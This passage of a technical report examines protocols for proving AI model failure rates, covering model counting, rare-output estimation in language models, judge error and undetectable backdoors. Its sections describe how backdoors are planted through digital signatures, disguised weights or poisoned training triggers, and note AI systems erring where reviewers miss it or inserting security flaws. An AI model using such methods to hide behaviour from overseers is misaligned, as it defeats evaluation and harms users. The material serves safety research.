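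Letting the judge choose randomly hardly helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits to keep the error to at most one in three. They also prove that the questions a judge can decide by reading only a logarithmic number of bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the class of questions that debate can decide efficiently when the judge also has a fixed table of advice for each input length.

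For all 2^100 seeds, the same formula gives only about 106 bits, but Alice would first have to write out 2^100 verdicts. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few bits are enough when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models come close to these numbers.

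## Counting failures in real networks

If a model fails on 2^50 of 2^100 seeds, a critic who tries seeds one at a time will practically never find a failing seed that matches the judge's hash. For small networks, a critic can search much faster by writing the network and the standard for failure as one logical formula. A *SAT solver* then looks for settings of the variables that make the formula true, and it can rule out large groups of inputs at once without running the network on any of them. Since 2019, researchers have used such solvers to count the inputs on which a network fails.

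### Halving the solutions at random

Estimating how many solutions a formula has is called approximate model counting, because logicians call a solution a "model". The leading program, ApproxMC, works as follows:

1. It picks a random subset of the variables and requires the number of 1s among them to be odd or even, as a coin toss decides. About half of the solutions meet this *parity constraint*.
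2. It adds more constraints of this kind until only a few dozen solutions are left, and lists them all.
3. If m constraints leave c solutions, it estimates the total as c × 2^m.
4. It repeats the procedure with new constraints and takes the median estimate.

Each constraint is one row of the random table A in the hashing protocol, together with one bit of b, so adding m constraints selects the inputs with a particular m-bit label. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a formula has 180 solutions and the program reports 184, which is the estimate when two constraints leave 46 solutions (46 × 2² = 184).

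With the usual settings, the program runs nine rounds, and in each round it adds constraints until fewer than 73 solutions are left. A round's estimate is off from the true count by more than a factor of 1.8 at most 36% of the time. The median can be that far off only if at least five of the nine estimates are, which happens at most 19% of the time.

In the hashing protocol, a debater shows that a solution exists. A solver can also show that no others remain, so its count bounds the number of solutions from above as well as below. The solver serves as the oracle in Stockmeyer's algorithm, but it can take impractically long on a hard formula.

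### Networks made of bits

In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) used ApproxMC to count failures of *binarized* networks, whose weights are 1 or −1 and whose neurons are either on or off. A neuron turns on if enough of its inputs have the right value, which is easy to express as a formula.

The researchers trained 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Some of these read handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 black or white pixels. For each of 30 test images, they counted the versions with a few flipped pixels that each network misread.

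| Neurons in each layer | Accuracy on test images | Misread with up to 2 pixels flipped | Misread with 5 pixels flipped | Unfinished counts with 5 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 22.3% | 0 of 30 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 27.9% | 0 of 30 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 4 of 30 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 38.7% | 17 of 30 |

The largest network was the most accurate on ordinary digits, but it misread more of the images with five flipped pixels than any other network. The second result is uncertain because more than half of the counts hadn't finished after 24 hours. Across all their tests, the researchers solved 1,025 of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, using one processor core per formula.

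These digit tests could have been done without a solver. There are about 75 million ways to flip five of 100 pixels, and a computer doing a billion operations a second could run the largest network on all of them in about an hour. Random sampling would be faster still for failure rates above 10%. The solver should be most useful for rare failures. Sampling takes longer the rarer the failures are, but Baluta and colleagues found that the solver's running time depended little on the number of solutions.

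Other tests had too many possible inputs to try one by one. In one test, the researchers trained networks to give a chosen answer whenever an image contained a small trigger pattern. One network did so on 77.7% of the test images with the pattern, but on only about 0.19% of all possible images with it. Most of the 2^96 possible images look like static, so we can learn little from the count about images that people would use. Baluta and colleagues suggest giving more likely inputs more weight, but left this for future work.

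They also tested for bias in networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using pairs of people who differ only in gender. For one network, they estimated that changing the gender raised the prediction above $50,000 in about 1.5 × 10^18 pairs. This took 16 minutes when the estimate could be off by up to a factor of 1.8, and more than three hours when it could be off by up to 10%. The two estimates differed by about 9%.

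A debater could use the same kind of solver in the hashing protocol, because the judge's hash adds only parity constraints to the formula, and ApproxMC's solver is built to handle those. The formula doesn't have to match human judgment exactly, because the judge still checks the input that the debater sends. If the formula wrongly includes some harmless answers as failures, the debater has to discard them and search again, but they don't mislead the judge.

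### Counting unsafe regions

A binarized network isn't a reliable substitute for an ordinary one, because the two generally fail on different inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts the failures of ordinary networks directly. Its exact method uses a verification program to check whether any input in a region violates a safety rule, and whether any input satisfies it. If all the inputs violate the rule or all satisfy it, the region is settled. Otherwise, the method cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half.

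The example network has two inputs between 0 and 1, each rounded to two decimal places. Adding up the inputs in the regions where every input fails gives 8,951 failures among 10,201 possible inputs, or 87.7%.

This resembles the dispute in which Alice counts failures in each half of the input space and Bob picks a half to challenge, except that a program checks every region. There are soon too many regions to check. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting failures is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula.

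The approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly cuts the input region in two and keeps one half at random, until the region is small enough to count its failures exactly. It then doubles that count once for every cut. If ten cuts leave a region with three failing inputs, the estimate is 3 × 2^10 = 3,072. To make the estimate steadier, the method finds a sample of failures and places each cut so that about half of the sample falls on each side. A poor sample makes the estimate less precise but still right on average.

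Markov's inequality turns this into a lower bound, as it did for the weighted checks of a critic's rule. Half of the smallest of seven estimates exceeds the true count with probability at most 1/128. Marzari and colleagues report that CountingProVe is practical for ACAS Xu, a neural network controller for avoiding aircraft collisions that researchers often use as a test case.

A distrustful judge could choose at random which half to keep, but would still need to trust the program that classifies whole regions as safe or unsafe. According to *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), such programs have repeatedly given wrong answers in annual competitions, and no fully verified proof checker exists for ordinary neural network verifiers.

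For a lower bound, the judge can test random inputs from the supposed failure regions instead of relying on these tools. Later methods produce suitable regions. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a method that uses a collection of decision trees to divide the input space into boxes, each defined by a range of values for each input variable, and keeps the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violations. With high confidence, these boxes cover at least a chosen fraction of the true failure set. The method then draws failing inputs from them to retrain the network.

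A critic could submit the boxes as a rule that generates failures. This use is newly derived from the earlier certificate. A computer can calculate the boxes' total size and confirm that they don't overlap, and the judge can check seven random points from them, as before.

However, the critic would have to avoid marking safe inputs as failures, and some methods are designed to allow that mistake. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) looks for situations in which a navigation system makes unsafe moves, such as turning towards a nearby coastline. Its method allows some safe situations to be marked as unsafe, because missing an unsafe one could cause an accident. That is sensible for steering a boat, but a critic who did the same would fail more of the judge's checks.

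Other researchers measure the probability of failure instead of counting failing inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network is safe when its inputs follow a known distribution. The method samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then uses regression trees to find regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probability of the unsafe regions is a lower bound on the failure rate, which a critic could use, and one minus the probability of the safe regions is an upper bound, which a developer could use. *BaB-prob* (2025) takes a related approach but divides cases by the values of neurons inside the network.

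Methods that cut up the input space work best when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of 100 inputs just once gives 2^100 boxes.

### Proofs that a count is right

A judge who distrusts a debater can't rely on a count from the debater's computer. Tan and colleagues solve this problem for ApproxMC with a certificate that a separate program can check.

A trusted random source first gives the same random bits to the counting program and the checker. For each of the nine rounds, the certificate states the number of constraints, m, and contains two lists. The first list has at least 73 solutions that meet the first m − 1 constraints, which shows that the program didn't stop too late. The second has every solution that meets all m constraints, and there must be fewer than 73.

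The checker confirms that the listed solutions are valid and distinct. To show that the shorter list is complete, a solver proves that the formula has no solutions once the listed ones are excluded, and another checker verifies each step of this proof. The counting program may have tried many values of m, but only the final one in each round needs such a proof.

The judge in the hashing protocol and the checker rely on different things:

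| | Judge in the hashing protocol | Checker of a certified count |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | The judge's own coin tosses | A trusted source of random bits |
| Meaning of failure | A person's verdict on each input | A formula that must describe both the network and the standard correctly |
| Reason to believe the result | A short argument about probabilities | A computer-checked proof of the same kind of argument |
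| Claim that no more failures exist | Not part of the protocol | A separate checker for proofs that a formula has no solutions |
| Software | Simple arithmetic for the hash | The two checkers and the code that connects them |

Tan and colleagues prove that, with the usual settings, the checker accepts a wrong count at most 20% of the time, no matter how the counting program behaves. More rounds reduce this probability. As in the hashing protocol, the formula must be final before the random bits appear, and every attempt must be counted.

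A certified count, unlike the hashing protocol, can also support a developer's claim that failures are rare, because a solver can prove that a formula has no further solutions.

A critic who wants to show only a lower bound doesn't need those proofs. If the judge fixes the number of constraints in advance, a long enough list of solutions is evidence by itself, as in the version of the hashing protocol where the critic must supply many failures with the same label.

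Tan and colleagues tested certified counting on 1,896 formulas from areas such as circuit design and planning. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, the ordinary program counted the solutions of 1,211 formulas. The version that writes certificates counted 1,202, and the checker confirmed 1,018 of those. With a certificate, the judge doesn't have to trust the debater's software, but checking took 4.6 times as long as counting on average.

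The work also uncovered mistakes the program's developers hadn't known about. The solver had a bug that routine testing with random formulas had missed. The random bits were slightly biased, which matters because the guarantee assumes each constraint is random. The published proof left out a condition that one step needed.

Yang and colleagues adapted the method for binarized networks and tested both versions on 960 questions about altered images from the benchmark by Baluta and colleagues. The general method certified 41 of the counts within the time limit of 5,000 seconds per program. Translating a network into an ordinary formula adds a huge number of variables, and the certificate has to record the value of every one for each solution. The new method treats each neuron as a single constraint and certified 827 counts. On the questions that both methods could handle, it was 218 times faster.

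For 125 of the 960 questions, the network never misread an altered image. The new method certified 124 of these results within a limit of 500 seconds. A developer could use such a certificate to prove that the network has no failures within a given number of pixel flips.

Exact counts avoid the need for trusted random bits. *count-catcher* (2026) turns certificates for exact counts into theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One of its theorems gives the number of 8 × 8 Latin squares, which are grids in which every row and column contains each of eight symbols once. There are about 1.09 × 10^20 of them, far too many to list. But this result doesn't show that the method would work on a neural network, whose behavior depends on thousands of separate weights rather than a few simple rules.

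### Estimating rare outputs of language models

The largest formulas that Baluta and colleagues could handle had about 3.5 million variables. Llama-2-7B has about 136,000 times as many weights as their largest network. If the number of variables grew in proportion to the number of weights, a formula for a single token would have about 480 billion variables, and more in practice because the weights aren't single bits. Researchers who study rare failures of language models therefore estimate the probability of failure instead of proving how many failures there are.

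Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways to do this on small models. They drew inputs from exactly specified sources, such as random hexadecimal characters. They chose output tokens with true probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they could measure only by running the models on billions of inputs. The estimation methods were limited to far fewer runs.

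Two of the methods searched for inputs that made the rare token more likely and used them for importance sampling. Another method, QLD, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it to values too rare to appear in the sample. The table gives the average errors (lower is better) from two sets of tests.

| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 6.5 | 6.9 |
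| QLD | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Importance sampling guided by gradients | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Importance sampling by a random walk | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate on average, but neither of its two versions was reliably better. In the first set, the gradient method had an error of 3.7 on hexadecimal characters, against 2.2 for the random walk. On text in capital letters, the gradient method had an error of 3.2, against 6.6 for the random walk. A critic who doesn't know the true probability can't tell which estimate to prefer.

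A judge can still use importance sampling safely by treating the distribution the critic found as a rule that generates failures. This requires an exactly known source, which these experiments had. With QLD, the judge would have to accept that the fitted distribution remains accurate for events nobody has observed, and would have no failing input to check.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also uses internal activity, but it estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The method keeps the samples that come closest to the rare behaviour, generates new ones near them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. If one in ten samples passes at each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million. The method was tested on models with one, two and four layers.

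Its estimates are right on average only if the assumed distribution of internal states matches the real one. Its samples are also internal states that might not arise from any prompt. A human judge can't say whether the model fails in such a state, just as nobody could judge the point (7, 10, 2) in the sumcheck example. A critic could use the estimate to decide what to claim, but would need another method to prove the claim.

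A judge could directly use the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, because it produces ordinary text. The method changes the original model's internal activity to create a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then samples answers from that second model. With 500 samples, a small fraction of what plain sampling would need, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

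The critic could supply the second model as its rule. A person who spent a minute on each answer could check 500 in just over eight hours. But the estimate is for a single prompt. To estimate the failure rate across all users, the judge would also have to draw prompts from real traffic, and if only one prompt in a million is dangerous, a random sample will probably miss it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses a similar idea but makes the model less safe in several steps.

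### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer may have only a few thousand test prompts but expect millions of users. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures at that larger scale. For each test prompt, they calculate the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output. These probabilities can show which prompts are riskier even if the model never produces the output during testing. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to the more dangerous prompts that a larger sample would contain.

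One of their forecasts is of the fraction of prompts for which this probability exceeds a threshold. They forecast fractions below 1/m, where m is the number of test prompts, so a test set would usually contain no such prompt. Full harmful answers tend to have tiny probabilities, so they used the probabilities of informative keywords instead for these tests.

They report that the forecasts worked well in all the settings they tried, and could predict behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The result depended heavily on which curve they used to extrapolate. They fitted a Gumbel tail, a shape statisticians use for the largest values in a sample. A log-normal curve underestimated the highest probabilities only moderately, but as a result it severely underestimated how many prompts would exceed the threshold.

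In a dispute, that choice would give a dishonest developer an easy way to make a model look safer. Even if both sides agreed on the curve beforehand, the judge couldn't confirm that it held beyond the test sample. A model could behave normally on every test prompt and fail badly on a few prompts of a different kind.

A forecast can be checked once enough people have used the model. If a developer predicts that one prompt in a million will exceed the threshold, a computer can calculate the probabilities for the next ten million prompts and count how many exceed it, which should be about ten if the forecast is right. A judge could use a record of accurate forecasts to decide how much weight to give the next one, but the record wouldn't prove that the next forecast was right.

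## Wrong verdicts and failures nobody can find

The hashing protocol measures the size of the set of inputs that the judge accepts as failures. If the judge sometimes mistakes a harmless answer for a failure, this set can be much larger than the true failure set, and a dishonest critic can win against a safe model. An honest critic can also lose against an unsafe model, because some models have an enormous number of failing inputs that nobody can find without a secret key.

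### A judge who errs once in 10,000 answers

Suppose a model fails on one seed in a billion, and the judge mistakes one harmless answer in 10,000 for a failure. A dishonest critic claims that the failure rate is one in a million, and the judge draws a block of 2^23 seeds. The block almost certainly contains no real failure (the expected number is 0.008), but it contains about 840 harmless answers that the judge would call failures. The critic needs only one of them, and by Chebyshev's inequality the block contains at least one with probability above 99.8%. If the judge made no mistakes, a false claim would succeed at most 1/16 of the time.

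The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let p be the true failure rate and φ the judge's false-positive rate, meaning the fraction of harmless answers that the judge takes for failures. If the judge recognises every real failure, the fraction of seeds that the judge accepts as failures is

a = p + (1 − p)φ.

A successful proof shows that a is at least c, the smaller rate that the protocol is designed to reject, so p is at least (c − φ)/(1 − φ). If c is no larger than φ, this bound is zero or negative, and a would be at least c even for a model that never fails. An unaided judge therefore can't certify any failure rate below the judge's own false-positive rate. If the judge overlooks real failures, the critic's claim only becomes harder to prove.

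In the seed protocol, c is 2^-27, so the judge's false-positive rate must be well below one in 134 million. To confirm this by testing, the judge would have to examine about 400 million harmless answers without a false alarm, which would take over 3,000 years of full-time work.

Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't help much. If φ is one in 10,000 and the critic claims a failure rate of one in a million, the judge accepts 1.01 answers in 10,000 when the claim is true and 1.00 when the model never fails. To tell these apart, the judge needs to know φ with a relative error below 1%. Measuring it that precisely takes at least 100 million checks, and somebody has to know the right verdict in each.

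### Careless mistakes and systematic ones

The critic in this example can predict which harmless answers the judge will get wrong. If the judge's attention instead lapsed at random, once in every 10,000 harmless answers, the critic would succeed with a harmless answer only one time in 10,000. Such lapses affect the hashing protocol much less than they affect sampling. With sampling, a judge who checked 40 million conversations would record about 4,000 false alarms, whereas with hashing the judge checks one case and will probably make no mistake. A second judge who errs independently reduces the critic's chance to one in 100 million.

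A systematic mistake is one the judge would make every time. For example, a judge who relies on an outdated dosing table will call some safe advice dangerous however often they reread it, and so will colleagues who use the same table. The critic can search the block for advice where the table is wrong.

Training may make this problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also predicts that AI systems with shared weights and training data will make more similar mistakes than people do. A panel of ten AI judges may therefore provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

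Because the judge sees only one case, the judge could spend a week on it, consult experts, or let the developer's debater argue that the answer is harmless. In the dosing example, the developer could produce the new table. But to bring a false claim's chance of success back to about 1/16, this examination would have to expose all but one in 13,000 of the judge's systematic mistakes. If it exposed 99% of them, the average block would still contain about eight unexposed mistakes, and the critic would win at least 88% of the time. The examination also can't correct a false belief that the judge, the experts and the developer all share.

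It may be easier to count only cases beyond reasonable dispute as failures, as the tool for proving software flaws did with leaks.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate rule for a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may change the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction, and Alice wins only if her argument survives the changes. In a dispute about a failure rate, the developer could take Bob's role and strike out a fraction ε of all seeds. If the model fails on less than that fraction, the developer can strike out every failure, and the critic loses even though the claim is true. If the model fails on a fraction 10ε, nine tenths of the failures remain. The rule guards against the judge's systematic mistakes, but the critic again can't prove a failure rate below the judge's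 error rate.

Bob couldn't write out such a large set of questions, so the proposal has a saved copy of him decide on one question at a time, as a form of cross-examination. Sampling questions can then show whether the copy strikes out too many. This test doesn't need a human judge, because it only counts how often the copy strikes out a question.

Choosing ε is harder. A commenter on the proposal asked how to measure it when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more time and expertise. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. That would produce a workable protocol, but it wouldn't show that the judge is accurate enough. The error rate also depends on who chooses the questions. A judge who is nearly always right about ordinary questions may do badly on the strange ones that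 trained debaters pick. In the seed protocol, the block is random, but the critic picks one seed out of 8.4 million to show the judge.

### When debate helps a weak judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested whether an opponent's objections correct a judge's mistakes, using programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In debate, a second copy of the strong model also examined the answer and said whether it agreed. In *consultancy*, the judge heard only the proposer. Debate's gains over consultancy are in percentage points of macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives equal weight to the "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in the cases it got right.

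| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

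Debate helped when the opponent was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tested the objection for itself. In one success, the judge had accepted a faulty program after trying the sample inputs. The opponent supplied a small input on which the program failed, and the judge traced the program on that input and changed its verdict. In one failure, the opponent pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for zero, but the judge dismissed the objection on the mistaken grounds that the program handled zero separately.

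The benefit came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. This is encouraging for the hashing protocol, where the critic proposes that one case is a failure and the developer's debater looks for the flaw. Long arguments may also be unnecessary, since where debate helped, removing the rebuttals after the opponent's first message left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. But the researchers tested only five pairs of models, and one of the gains shrank when they simplified the judge's instructions.

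Debate also helps people, at least on some contested topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Two AI advisers arguing opposite sides made the judges 4% to 10% more accurate than a single adviser did. Sceptical judges who started with the wrong view gained 4.7%, while mainstream judges gained up to 15.2% on claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time overall, and AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time.

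Such gains may not last. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people supervise AI systems. They concluded that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

None of these experiments comes close to one mistake in 134 million. They used difficult questions, and a judge would make far fewer mistakes on a random sample of harmless answers. But a dishonest critic would look for the difficult ones.

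Automated judges face the same limit. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates scenarios and measures how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher has specified. The tool's verdicts correlate strongly with human labels, and it reliably separates ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. These results make it useful for comparing models that misbehave often, but they don't establish whether it raises a false alarm once in a thousand scenarios or once in a million.

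### Backdoors that need a key

Even with a perfect judge, a critic has to find a failing input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that every input to a model can have a failure close to it that only one party can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount. The company could then secretly sell this service to applicants.

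Their first method uses *digital signatures*. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The company treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. It adds a routine to the model that checks the signature and changes the model's answer whenever the signature is valid. To make the model fail on an input, the company signs the message part and writes the signature into the rest.

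Suppose the message has a million bits, the signature has 512, and each message has exactly one valid signature. The model then fails on 2^1,000,000 inputs, and anyone with the signing key can turn any input into a failure by changing at most 0.05% of it. But a random input fails with probability only 2^-512. A critic who claims 2^1,000,000 failures is right, but without the key can't complete the second step of the hashing protocol, which is to find a failing input with the right label. Even after studying the model's code, the critic can't find any failing input at all.

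The key-holder could prove the claim with a variation on the generating-rule certificate that is new to this report. The judge picks random messages, and the key-holder returns each with a valid signature. Seven successes in a row are strong evidence that at least half of the 2^1,000,000 messages give failing inputs, and different messages give different inputs. The key stays secret. But the key-holder is probably the company that planted the backdoor, which has a strong reason to keep quiet.

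This method doesn't hide the checking routine, so a critic who can read the model's code could also point to the routine and explain that valid signatures exist and change the answer. To accept this, the judge would have to follow an argument about the code instead of checking a case.

The second method from Goldwasser and colleagues rules out that argument too. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, in which the training procedure picks the first set of weights at random and never changes them. The dishonest trainer instead picks them from a slightly different distribution that contains a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the sign of every hidden value, which reverses the decision. Telling these weights from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe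 are intractable.

If a backdoor is undetectable, no critic with realistic computing power can usually win against backdoored models but not against clean ones. If one could, running the critic and the judge together would detect the backdoor, which would contradict the proof that nobody can detect it. The argument covers every protocol, including debates between two AI systems, as long as no one involved has the key or unlimited computing power.

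With the second method, anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, and can then make any other input fail. An honest critic would therefore need only one leaked pair to produce failures. The first method doesn't have this weakness because it uses signatures, and seeing even many signed examples doesn't help anyone produce a new one.

### Defending against backdoors

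A user can weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with random noise added, so that small, precise changes to the input have little effect. The user has to add enough noise to disrupt the attacker's changes, but too much makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it.

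Further training is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but standard training methods leave it unchanged. If the attacker tampered only with the random choices made before training, the user could supply those choices and demand a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. That works when the company provides only computing power, but it is much harder when the user also relies on the company's expertise to design the training.

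Backdoors planted through training data are easier to reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who influences a model only by labelling training examples as triggers or ordinary inputs. Because the model learns the trigger from these labels, a defender with as many correctly labelled examples can repeat the attacker's procedure and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

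Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker trained the model to respond to secret triggers with a fixed hostile phrase. When the trigger was a number of at least 512 in one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's did so with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, accuracy was about 50% for both sides, no better than guessing.

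To use this method, a critic would first need examples of triggers. In another of Kaneko's tests, the backdoor responded only when a text contained every string from a secret list. The defender used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and ran the backdoored model to see which ones worked. For lists of one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. A critic who recovered a short list could submit it as a rule that generates failures.

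The result doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who did this in 2024 with cryptographic functions in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to Kaneko, Christiano and colleagues found in 2025 that no efficient defender can reliably flag the triggers as they arrive if the attacker can choose any function computable by a circuit of moderate size. They assumed that a strong form of cryptographic code-hiding is possible.

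### Why failures lie close to most inputs

Models can also have failures close to most inputs without anyone planting them. When inputs have many independent parts, even a rare set is within a fairly small distance of almost every input. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, apply a version due to Talagrand. It assumes that an input has n parts drawn independently, and that the distance between two inputs is the number of parts in which they differ. If the failure rate is p, the fraction of inputs with a failure at most b changes away is at least

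1 − e^(−b²/n)/p.

For n = 10,000 and a failure rate of one in 100, at least 99% of inputs have a failure within 304 changes. This distance rises to 430 changes for a failure rate of one in a million and 504 for one in a billion, so it less than doubles when failures become ten million times rarer.

For example, suppose an input is a sequence of 10,000 coin tosses and the model fails if at least 5,238 are heads, which happens in about one in a million sequences. About 99% of sequences have at least 4,884 heads, and changing at most 354 tails to heads turns any of these into a failure.

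A critic who didn't know this rule might try changing 430 tosses at random. Some changes would add heads and others would remove them, so the total would typically move by only about 21. A sequence with 5,000 heads needs 238 more, so random changes of this size would practically never be enough.

The general theorem from Mahloujifar and colleagues gives no better method, because they prove it by contradiction. If at least half of all inputs were far from every failure, then by concentration nearly every input, including at least one failure, would be close to one of them. But that input would then be close to a failure, which contradicts the assumption. The proof shows that nearby failures exist without identifying any.

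Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody later found an algorithm that does identify them (*Computational Concentration of Measure*, 2019). The algorithm goes through the parts of an input in order, each time filling in the remaining parts at random many times to estimate how likely a failure is. It changes the current part if that would raise the likelihood by a large enough factor. It needs only random inputs and a way to test whether each is a failure. They also proved that some simpler searches need exponentially many tests, including any search that chooses all its tests in advance.

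The running time grows with 1/p, since estimating a probability of one in a million takes millions of runs. A critic might have enough compute for failures that common. For the signature backdoor, 1/p is 2^512, so the algorithm is useless there.

In the hashing protocol, the critic has to find a failure with the label that the judge drew, and closeness to a particular input doesn't matter. With 77-bit labels, such failures are 2^77 times rarer than failures in general, so the guarantee on the algorithm's running time is correspondingly weaker. In the seed protocol, the critic does better by solving the judge's equations and searching the block.

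The theorem also can't replace the protocol, because it shows that a known failure rate implies nearby failures, not that nearby failures imply a high failure rate. With the signature backdoor, every input has a failing neighbour, but a random input fails with probability 2^-512. A critic who shows that a small change makes almost any input fail has shown that an attacker could exploit the model, but not that the model fails often in ordinary use.

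### How far the theorems apply

Words in a real prompt depend on one another, so prompts don't satisfy the theorem's assumption of independent parts. The bits of a random seed are independent, but the theorem is of little use for them. For 100-bit seeds and a failure rate of one in a million, it guarantees that 99% of seeds are within 43 changed bits of a failing one. Two random seeds differ in only about 50 bits anyway, and changing one bit of a seed may produce a completely different prompt.

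In 2019 it was still unclear whether natural images are concentrated in this way, and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for measuring it from a dataset. The definition of a failure matters too. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that one family of theorems counts any small change that alters the model's prediction, while another requires the new prediction to be wrong. Only the second kind is relevant in a dispute about failures, since a model should sometimes change its answer when the input changes.

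A related theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) could help a developer. It applies to images with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each pixel. If the model misreads at least a fraction μ of these noisy images, at least half of them are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of one in a million, this distance is about 4.75σ. The noise itself moves an image of 10,000 pixels by about 100σ, so errors that are rare under noise can still be very close to many noisy images.

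A developer can use the theorem in reverse to support a claim that failures are rare, without searching for any. If more than half of the noisy images have no error within 4.75σ, the error rate must be below one in a million. A judge could estimate that proportion from a sample of a few dozen noisy images if a verification program could certify that there were no errors within that distance of each one. This would work only for this kind of noise and for networks that such programs can handle.

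### Searching for bad contexts

For language models, the practical problem is to find a prompt that makes a previously well-behaved model misbehave. *Eliciting bad contexts* defines a bad context as a situation in which a model would act maliciously, for instance by inserting a security flaw into code, even though it acts innocently in a related situation. Anyone can easily confirm a bad context by running the model in it and looking at the output. Finding one probably requires access to the model's internal activity, and according to the post, none of the approaches it considers works yet.

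One suggestion is to find internal patterns associated with bad behaviour and then search for text that activates them. The post also discusses debaters that have learned during training to avoid a certain kind of counterargument, even though it would change who wins. Treating the missing counterargument as a bad context might reveal it. If that took a lot of computing power, developers could do it occasionally and train the debaters on the results.

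The post says a model might know that some bad context exists but be unable to construct it, like the critic without the key. But it treats this as a minor part of the problem in practice, and argues that solving the other cases would remove much of the risk.

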